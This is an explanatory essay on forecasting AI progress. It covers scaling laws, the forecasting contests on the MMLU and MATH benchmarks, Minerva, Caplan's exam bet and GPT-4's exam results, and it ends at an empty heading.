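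Arithmetic, by contrast, improved suddenly at the largest size. The second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, could add or subtract two-digit numbers about half the time and got less than 10% on every harder kind of arithmetic problem. The largest got 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. On the hardest round of ANLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller version did no better than guessing, while the largest closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best known result. Some tasks, such as turning a reversed word back round, were beyond all eight versions.

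Part of the jump in arithmetic comes from the scoring, which gave credit only if the whole answer was right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get one three-digit answer in eight right, while a model that gets each digit right 90% of the time will get nearly three in four. Still, someone who had seen only the scores of the seven smaller versions would have had little reason to expect that the eighth could do arithmetic.

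### The scaling law

Loss behaved far more regularly than the test scores. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the smallest with only 768, on amounts of text ranging from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly mattered if the number of parameters was the same. What mattered was scale: the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute. For compute, they fitted the formula

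L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C is the training compute, provided that the developer divides it well between a larger model and more text. The constant C₀ is 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

This is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.891, a reduction of about 11%.

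| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | – |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.20 |

Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. If compute quadruples every year, the loss falls by 7% a year and halves in ten years. So rapid exponential growth in compute produces a slow exponential decline in loss. From the first row to the last, the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token rises from 7% to 19%.

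GPT-3 was a real test of the formula because its training took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, far more than any model used in the original fit. Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. Several people, including Kaplan, worked on both papers, so the group was checking its own prediction, but it had published that prediction four months before the result.

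### Why the loss did not reveal the skills

Most tokens in a text depend on grammar, stock phrases and common facts, so these dominate the average loss. A skill such as arithmetic helps only with the rare token that is the answer to a sum. If one token in 10,000 is such an answer, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.0003. That drop is too small to notice on a chart of the loss, even though the improvement would be obvious to anyone who gave the model a sum.

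The writer Gwern Branwen similarly argues in his 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that a model memorises an enormous number of facts before it learns to reason, because facts reduce the loss a great deal and reasoning only occasionally helps predict the next token. If he is right, the skills people care about most may come late, when the loss is falling very little.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, whose steady rise gives no indication of the technologies behind it. OpenAI could tell from their formula that a larger model would predict text better, but someone had to build the model to find out whether it could add numbers.

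### Two weak points in the formula

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, so with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5 times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which had fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind corrected this advice in work best known for their model Chinchilla. They found that model size and text should grow in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about three times as much of each. By this standard, GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The loss still fell smoothly with compute, but the number of parameters became a poor guide to how good a model was.

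Kaplan and colleagues found the second weakness themselves. Because their recipe adds text slowly as compute grows, the formula for compute must eventually predict a lower loss than the formula for text allows. The two formulas meet at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, though the researchers thought the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They expected the law to fail there or earlier, and speculated that a model at that point might have learned everything predictable in human text. That point seemed many orders of magnitude away in January 2020, but four months later GPT-3 had used more than a third of that compute.

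### Who expected scaling to continue

Branwen is the best-known outsider who expected the trend to continue. In 2020 he called this view the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger versions of the same simple networks, with more data and compute, will keep gaining more general abilities. Two years later, he argued that the trend had held and that plain large models had made whole families of hand-designed systems obsolete. He thought many sceptics judged AI by free products such as old versions of Google Translate, which were far behind the best laboratory models.

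By his account, the GPT-3 paper met with "much scoffing", and most people concluded that OpenAI had wasted a fortune on moderate gains. Half a year later, after people had seen what GPT-3 could write, researchers were saying they had predicted it all along. He felt vindicated, so he may exaggerate how united the sceptics were. But the paper's results did give the sceptics some support. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, compared with 69.0 for BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model from 2018 with about 300 million parameters, and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system.

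Brown and colleagues quote critics who made a more specific argument. Two successive record-setting models, with about 8 and 17 billion parameters, had scored 66.5% and 68.0% on LAMBADA. Because doubling the size had added only 1.5 points, the critics wrote, expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

The critics had extrapolated the effect of size fairly well. At 1.5 points per doubling of model size, a model as large as GPT-3 would reach about 73%, and GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples in the prompt. With examples, however, it scored 86.4%, and the version with 2.7 billion parameters also beat the previous record, held by a model six times larger. The examples made it clear that the answer had to be a single word that finishes the sentence. The critics had not considered that someone might find a better way to use the models.

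The OpenAI researchers were optimistic about scaling, but some also had doubts. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving and suggested that "big models may be more important than big data", which Hoffmann's result later undercut. Brown and colleagues called further scaling promising but wrote that scaling up pure text prediction would probably run into limits. They argued that training treats every token as equally important, whereas a useful assistant has to pursue goals. The models also lacked any experience of the physical world and needed far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. These doubts applied only to pure prediction, and Brown and colleagues proposed learning from human judgements and adding images as other ways to make progress.

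Branwen was right about scaling, but in 2022 he wrongly predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. The success of ChatGPT a few months later pushed all of them into doing so, and he has since called the prediction his most important mistake.

### What an observer could extrapolate to GPT-4

Suppose someone in 2021 expected GPT-4 to use 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. Kaplan's formula then predicts a loss 21% lower. If GPT-4 instead used 10 times as much compute, the predicted reduction would be 11%, and if it used 1,000 times as much, 29%. Because the exponent is small, lowering the loss takes a lot of compute, but the loss is also easy to forecast, since even a large error in the compute estimate changes it only slightly.

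However, the observer had to trust the formula outside its range. Even ten times GPT-3's compute was past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected the formula to fail. In 2021, before Hoffmann's correction, there was no strong reason to dismiss that warning. The safest prediction was that the loss would keep falling for a while, perhaps more slowly. OpenAI later did better, predicting GPT-4's loss from much smaller training runs.

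There was less evidence for forecasting abilities than for forecasting loss. An observer could expect better average scores and fewer failures on tasks that GPT-3 had begun to manage, such as four-digit addition, which it got right about a quarter of the time. For tasks on which every model so far had done no better than guessing, past results were consistent with almost any forecast, because arithmetic had improved sharply from one model size to the next while reversing words had not improved at all. The observer also could not know how much GPT-4 would gain from training on human judgements, which charts of compute did not include. To predict a score on a particular test, forecasters had to guess how loss would translate into scores, and in 2021 they began to do so for two new benchmarks, MMLU and MATH.

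## The first forecasting contests on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2022, and how they came out

Researchers, most of them at Berkeley, created MMLU and MATH with the aim of making tests that would stay hard for language models for more than a year. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of both, then commissioned forecasts of how fast the best scores would rise. By the first deadline, in June 2022, the best score on MATH was four times the forecast. Some forecasters did much better the following year. Tournaments on wider sets of questions do not show that people always expect AI progress to come later than it does.

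### MMLU and MATH

Models matched or beat people on each of the standard language tests of 2018 and 2019 about a year after its release. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a harder test, with 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. People recruited on Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert level at 89.8%, using the scores of the top 5% of exam candidates where available and educated guesses for the rest.

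Three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. This jump between sizes was much like the one in arithmetic. But UnifiedQA, which had only 11 billion parameters and which its developers had fine-tuned on other sets of questions, scored higher, at 48.9%.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) followed in March 2021 with MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American secondary-school competitions. The model has to write its own answer, which a program checks against the correct one. For comparison, six university students each attempted 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. One who dislikes mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school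 students, solved 18.

The best model on MATH, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in mathematics, scored 6.9%. Between the smallest GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters, 5.4%) and the largest (1.5 billion), accuracy rose by only about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, or about 10³⁵ parameters, compared with about 10¹¹ in GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that size alone would not solve MATH and that the field would probably need new algorithms. They also found that accuracy fell when models wrote out a solution before giving the answer.

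### The contest of August 2021

Steinhardt put his questions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted what the best published scores on MATH, MMLU and two computer vision tests would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each forecaster gave a probability distribution, which states how likely they thought each possible score was. The median is the score they thought the result was equally likely to fall above or below, and a 90% interval usually leaves out 5% of the probability at each end. The prizes were small, about $20 per person for each question and year.

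| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals, but progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters had. Their median forecast for 2025 was 52%, which he found so high that he wondered how they had arrived at it, but a model nearly reached that score three years early. He believed most of his colleagues' forecasts would have been less accurate than his. Planned Obsolescence, a blog that reviewed these contests in 2023, found no advance predictions from other researchers to confirm this.

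DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, set a record of 60.0% on MMLU in December 2021. This was about ten weeks after the contest closed, and the score was already above the forecast for June 2022. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla raised the record to 67.5% with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, because it had a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

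### How Minerva got from 7% to 50%

The record on MATH rose in a single step when *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Google's Minerva on the day of the contest's first deadline. The Google researchers started from PaLM, the company's general language model, and continued its training on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They preserved the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often lost.

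Minerva's prompt contained four worked examples, so the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. For the headline result, it attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers counted its most common final answer as its response. This majority vote helps because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right. If a model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts and the other 70% are spread over 20 wrong answers, the right answer easily wins the vote.

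The researchers tested three sizes, which makes it possible to see how much each change contributed.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The pessimists were right about the effect of model size. Extending the GPT-2 trend to 540 billion parameters gives a score of about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8%, though the comparison is rough because the GPT-2 models had received extra mathematical training and PaLM had not. Almost all of the improvement came from training on mathematical text, which added 25 points to the largest model's score, and from majority voting among a model's answers, which added 17. The smallest Minerva, in a single attempt, beat a PaLM more than 60 times its size. With voting, the 62-billion-parameter version passed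 40%, a score that would have taken 10³⁵ parameters on the size trend.

Problems from old competitions are available online, so Minerva might have memorised the answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the 62-billion version had solved and found none of them in the web pages it had trained on. When they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, accuracy did not clearly fall. Because the scoring was based only on the final answer, they also checked a sample of solutions by hand, and estimated that about 8% of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

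Nobody could have predicted this from a trend line drawn in 2021. The few results on MATH showed only what happened when developers made models larger, not what would happen if a large company trained one on mathematics. The record also could not rise until somebody published a better score. OpenAI's davinci-002, already publicly available, got 19.1% when the Google researchers tested it, but the published record was still 6.9%. If Google had released its paper a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

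A forecaster in 2021 could have allowed for this without predicting it. Suppose they gave a 70% chance that nobody would make a serious attempt, leaving the record near 10%, and a 30% chance that someone would, with every score from 20% to 60% equally likely. Their median would be about 10%, lower than the actual forecast. But they would still give a score above 50% a 7.5% chance, so the real result would fall inside their 90% interval.

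### Forecasting from sources of improvement

After the first round, Steinhardt decided to register his own forecasts. His research group spent an hour listing what might raise the record on MATH by June 2023, and by how much (Steinhardt, 2022, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*).

He thought the largest gain could come from a better way of choosing among a model's many attempts. For at least 68% of the problems, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva produced a correct and properly reasoned solution in 256 attempts, but majority voting picked the right answer for only 43%. Perfect selection would therefore add about 25 points, and he could easily imagine a gain of 8. He estimated another gain from Chinchilla, which performed about as well as a PaLM-style model four times larger. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added 7 points, so using Chinchilla's training method with the same amount of compute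 might add about 4.

Taking the items together, he expected a gain of 21 points, to 71%, if a large organisation tried to improve the score. He put the chance that nobody would make significant progress at 12%. Leading language models had appeared at a rate of about 1.7 a year, and if they arrive at random, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. A similar calculation for major papers on mathematics gave 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but he raised this because the two kinds of work tend to slow down together and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

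He checked his estimate by extrapolating the record score, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that pace, it would reach 85% in another year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a sudden leap, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace and again got 71%. He then raised his median to 73%, closer to the forecast on Metaculus, a website that scores thousands of people on the accuracy of their predictions. He gave scores below 55% and above 90% a 10% chance each.

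In June 2023 the record was 69.6%, which OpenAI researchers had reached by fine-tuning GPT-4. Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a result that low or lower. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) checked whether his reasoning had also been right. The table compares his expectations with his later guesses about where the gain came from.

| Source of improvement on MATH | Expected in 2022 (points) | Estimated afterwards (points) |
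|---|---|---|
| Better selection among many attempts | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and text | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More training text in general | Not considered | 2 |

The later estimates add up to 18 points, and the actual gain was 19.3. They are rough, since OpenAI had not revealed GPT-4's size or much about its training, but they suggest that his forecast of the total was more accurate than his forecasts for the individual sources. Better selection, which he had ranked first, contributed nothing to the official result. It did add about 10 points in the same OpenAI paper, but the method used training data that the contest's rules excluded. Larger gains from other sources made up for this. Listing several sources is useful partly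 because the forecaster does not have to know which of several plausible improvements will work.

On MMLU, Steinhardt started from the fact that the best two models had different strengths. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla had 54.9%. These make up a third of the test, so a model that combined the two would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. To this he added either 5 points for other improvements or 10.8 for a continuation of past progress at a somewhat slower pace, and chose a median of 82%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, his 66th percentile.

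The Metaculus crowd made forecasts similar to Steinhardt's and did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters again did badly on MMLU, where the result fell far outside their distribution, but the MATH result was within their range. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5%, below the 74.2% that a developer could expect from combining two existing models. They could enter forecasts until mid-August, a month after Steinhardt had published his reasoning.

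As Steinhardt acknowledges, two good forecasts by one person prove little about his method. He also set the rules and judged the results, though he had announced the rules in advance. Soon after the deadline, another group reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code. Readers of his review disagreed about whether that score should count, because the students in the original comparison had worked without calculators. Counting it would have added 15 points to the official result, nearly as much as the official gain for the year.

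### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 involved 169 people. Roughly half were superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments) and half were experts on particular risks such as AI or pandemics. They forecast alone and then in groups, and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

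The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) evaluates the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of the tournament's 172. Four of them are about AI performance, and for each of these the institute compared the actual result with the probability each group had given it.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
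| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts had given the three benchmark results probabilities of 20% to 45%, so these results were higher than they expected but not shocking. The Olympiad result was a real surprise to both groups. The four results were not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them, and a forecaster who underestimated it once was likely to be wrong on every question. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the probabilities, which for the superforecasters would give about 1 in 32,000.

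Knowledge of the field seems to have helped on these questions, but the experts and the other group were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual participants, expert or not, also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute warns that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

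### Evidence against a general bias

The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not habitually underestimate new technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less than it did.

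Forecasts about AI do not always err in the same direction. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, and by June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. To test for bias, its analyst looked at where each result fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, the results should be spread evenly over the percentiles, with a tenth of them in the lowest tenth, for example. The results were spread evenly when all the questions were taken together, but the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

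The forecasts showed no overall bias because errors on different subjects cancelled out. Some of the questions about computing power were also less relevant than they sound, because they were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do not train AI models. The lack of overall bias is little evidence of the forecasts' quality, since they were only slightly better than assuming that every outcome within the allowed range was equally likely.

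The forecasts in an earlier survey, run by the researcher Katja Grace in 2016, look more accurate at first. Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and found no consistent bias. By his count, the researchers' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and only one result fell outside their 90% interval. They had expected AI to manage the history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it did.

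His table gives a slightly different count, with at least seven milestones that came later than predicted or were overdue. More importantly, Planned Obsolescence points out that language and programming advanced faster than the researchers had expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. An employer relying on the survey would have expected software that writes reports too late and robots too early.

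Another reason for caution is that 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly 2026, ten years after the survey, including those for all six milestones that AI reached early. The researchers may have said "ten years" about anything that seemed moderately hard, and some of those guesses were bound to look reasonable. Also, nobody in 2023 could yet grade the distant predictions. The researchers' median date for AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2051, which now looks decades too late given the gold-medal result at the Olympiad in July 2025.

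### Wrong trends, narrow intervals and stale information

MMLU is the clearest case of forecasters getting the trend wrong. Their median was too low in 2022 and again in 2023, even though the record score had risen in several steps and they had a year of new results to learn from. When forecasters misjudge a trend, results keep falling on the same side of their median. Wider intervals would have made the error less visible, but the median would still have been too low.

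The MATH forecast for 2022 failed mainly because the intervals were too narrow. A median of 13% was defensible, but the forecasters considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought the limit might have hurt his MMLU forecast, but that the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

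Other forecasts were already out of date when people made them. In the first stage of the persuasion tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva had just scored 50.3%, and Steinhardt attributes the forecast to the superforecasters not knowing about that result. The AI experts may have done better at that stage only because they did know about it.

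Even specialists can miss progress that has already happened. In Grace's second survey, in the summer of 2022, the researchers' median date for an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027, although by Alexander's account a program had reached that level in 2019. Most respondents worked on other things and had no reason to follow poker. Looking up the current record would have prevented this mistake, but it would not have helped anyone foresee Minerva. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted dates for the milestones became later by a median of three years, as if many people were again picking a comfortable distance from the present.

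These errors can all be explained without exponential growth bias, because the forecasters were predicting percentages and dates, and MATH did not follow an exponential before 2022. The persuasion tournament did include a question closer to the laboratory experiments, on the cost of the most expensive training run by 2030. The experts began with much higher estimates than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, and the two groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate in 2023 and predicted that a single run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. We cannot tell from the low estimates alone whether the participants had neglected compounding.

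## The arrival of GPT-4, 2022 to 2023: what jumped and what had been predicted

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on GPT-3.5. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, heard from a colleague that such programs could already beat most economics students. He doubted it, so he gave ChatGPT the midterm from his autumn labour economics course. He expected it to get a C−, his usual grade for students who repeat relevant slogans without much understanding. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, published in January 2023, he reported a score of 31 out of 100, where an A starts at 60. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 73 on the same exam.

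### Caplan's bet

Between the two results, Caplan had bet that AI would not do this well for years. In *AI Bet!*, he argued from a base rate, meaning how often something happens in similar cases. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies are heavily oversold and deliver too little, and he doubted that AI was an exception. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, took the other side for $500.

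By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins if it earns at least an A− on five of the six, on the scale Caplan uses for his students. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking was unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, the colleague whose enthusiasm had helped prompt the test, or to another economist both men accept.

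Caplan's reference class included every kind of new technology, but the bet was about exam marks, and he could have looked up a record of those. The best published score on MMLU, which includes economics questions, had risen from 43.9% to about 75% in a little over two years. One of Caplan's readers objected more generally that someone who always applies this base rate will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters. A base rate is still a sensible place to start when a forecaster knows little else. In the persuasion tournament of 2022, predicting no change did better than most individual participants.

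The terms were stricter than they look. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI has a 50% chance of an A on each exam, independently of the others, the chance of at least five As in six is

6 × 0.5⁶ + 0.5⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%.

So Caplan could expect steady improvement and still be confident of winning. After GPT-4's result, he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%, which corresponds to roughly a 90% chance of the AI getting an A on each exam. Raising that chance from 50% to 90% nearly reversed the odds of the bet.

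Barnett had already run the exam himself, and graded the answers in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

| Question (maximum points) | ChatGPT, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labour (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing of car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
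| Landsburg on immigration (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and the choice to study (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the financial return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Gains from immigration (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 31 | 73 | 66 |

The two GPT-4 columns differ partly because the model wrote different answers each time. On credit markets it answered "True" for Barnett and "False" for Caplan. Marks for single questions therefore mean little, but both totals are well above 60. Barnett gave the lower total, even though he stood to gain from a high one. GPT-4 did worst on the mechanics question, which needs only basic supply and demand. If licensing reduces the number of mechanics and demand for repairs stays the same, wages rise, but GPT-4 answered both times that they might not.

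Caplan suspected that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his January blog post. That was unlikely, because OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, before his students sat the exam. To check, he tried a midterm from a course he had never taught before. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, dated 3 April 2023 in a bibliography entry, he reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. He marked severely, taking off points on a question about a universal basic income partly because the answer was milder than his own view.

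Caplan did not concede, and the bet appears to still be open. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) counts more than 20 public bets by him without a loss. But in early 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning this one, according to a list of related questions on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

That page is about another bet, in which Barnett himself was too sceptical. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought extremely dangerous AI might be three to seven years away. Barnett wrote in November 2022, before ChatGPT, that he would probably lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded in December. One of the two later explained on the Manifold page that he had not thought carefully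 about the milestones in the bet. If he had extrapolated past trends, he would have seen that they would lose unless progress slowed down a lot.

### The exam GPT-4 failed

Two days after Caplan's second post, Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, published the opposite result on his blog, The Big Questions. His post, *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, used nine questions from recent final exams in his second-year course. ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4.

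In one question, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. GPT-4 was asked which fruit someone should buy if they like both equally and care about society as a whole. It wrongly chose the pear, on the grounds that competitive markets are efficient and monopolies are not. A competitive price equals the cost of producing one more pear, while a monopolist charges more than the cost of producing one more apple. At equal prices, the apple is therefore cheaper to produce, so buying it uses fewer resources.

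In another question, 100 people queue for raspberries at a controlled price while the government hands out free coffee. Each cup costs $1 and is worth 75 cents to the drinker. GPT-4 subtracted the value from the cost and got a social cost of $25. Landsburg's answer is $100, because free coffee attracts more people to the queue until the extra waiting cancels out its whole benefit.

In both cases GPT-4 applied a familiar rule where it didn't fit. Caplan's questions are more straightforward, and the two answers he gave full marks on his first exam both explained what an author had argued. Landsburg also gave very little partial credit. In a question about an amusement park, GPT-4 correctly worked out the owner's profit before a change, but Landsburg gave it no points because students should be able to do that before they start the course. Grading like this can hide a good deal of improvement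 between ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Landsburg also made a mistake in his marking. In a question about how many families leave town when the grocery shops merge into a monopoly, he used the wrong monopoly price and answered four. His equations give a price of $7.50, which leaves each family about $45 a month worse off. Nobody was willing to pay more than $25 a month for housing there, so all 20 families would leave. GPT-4 still deserved its zero, because it had the monopoly charging the same price as competing shops.

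Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024) reports that a year later, Anthropic's strongest model at the time did similarly badly on some of the same questions. Models have improved so much since March 2024 that this result doesn't show what they can do now.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on standard exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the models on several dozen exams and benchmarks. The percentiles in the table are OpenAI's estimates of how the models rank among human test-takers.

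| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for lawyers | 213 of 400 (10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| LSAT, for entry to law school | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| SAT mathematics, for entry to college | 590 of 800 (70th) | 700 of 800 (89th) |
| GRE quantitative, for graduate school | 147 of 170 (25th) | 163 of 170 (80th) |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC, a school exam | Grade 1 of 5 | Grade 4 of 5 |
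| AP English Literature | Grade 2 of 5 | Grade 2 of 5 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |

The improvement was large but uneven. GPT-4 did no better at English literature, and its 30 points in the mathematics contest equal the average score from guessing every answer. The change on MMLU was fairly regular. GPT-3 got 56% of the questions wrong, GPT-3.5 30% and GPT-4 14%, so each new model made about half as many errors as the one before.

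The bar exam got the most attention. Most candidates score near the middle, so a model's percentile can rise very quickly as its score improves steadily through that range. The percentile also depends on the comparison group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez concluded that OpenAI's 90th percentile figure seemed to come from a comparison with people who took the exam in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, and they score lower as a group. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it would be at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed, with a much weaker result on the essays.

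After the correction, GPT-4 looks like an ordinary successful candidate rather than an outstanding one. Its 85-point gain over GPT-3.5 is unchanged, and GPT-3.5 would also have ranked lower in July.

Another possible problem is that some of the questions were in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI searched for overlaps, scored each exam with and without the affected questions, and reported the lower result. The search may have missed some overlaps. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten easy programming problems from before its training data ended and none of ten recent ones. Caplan's two exams are valuable here because nobody had published them when OpenAI trained the model.

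Forecasters in 2021 could not say how much GPT-4 would gain from training on human judgements. OpenAI later reported that it gained almost nothing on multiple-choice exams, averaging 73.7% before this training and 74.0% after. The training made GPT-4 easier and safer to use, but the exam results came almost entirely from predicting text on a larger scale.

Many specialists were surprised. Planned Obsolescence quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years and said the progress had caught him "completely" off guard. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that he and many others had not expected such a leap. People who had expected it had less reason to comment publicly, so statements like these are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

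Surveys are better evidence. In Katja Grace's second survey, in the summer of 2022, AI researchers expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay or beat an expert at answering questions that are easy to look up. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey.

### What OpenAI had predicted

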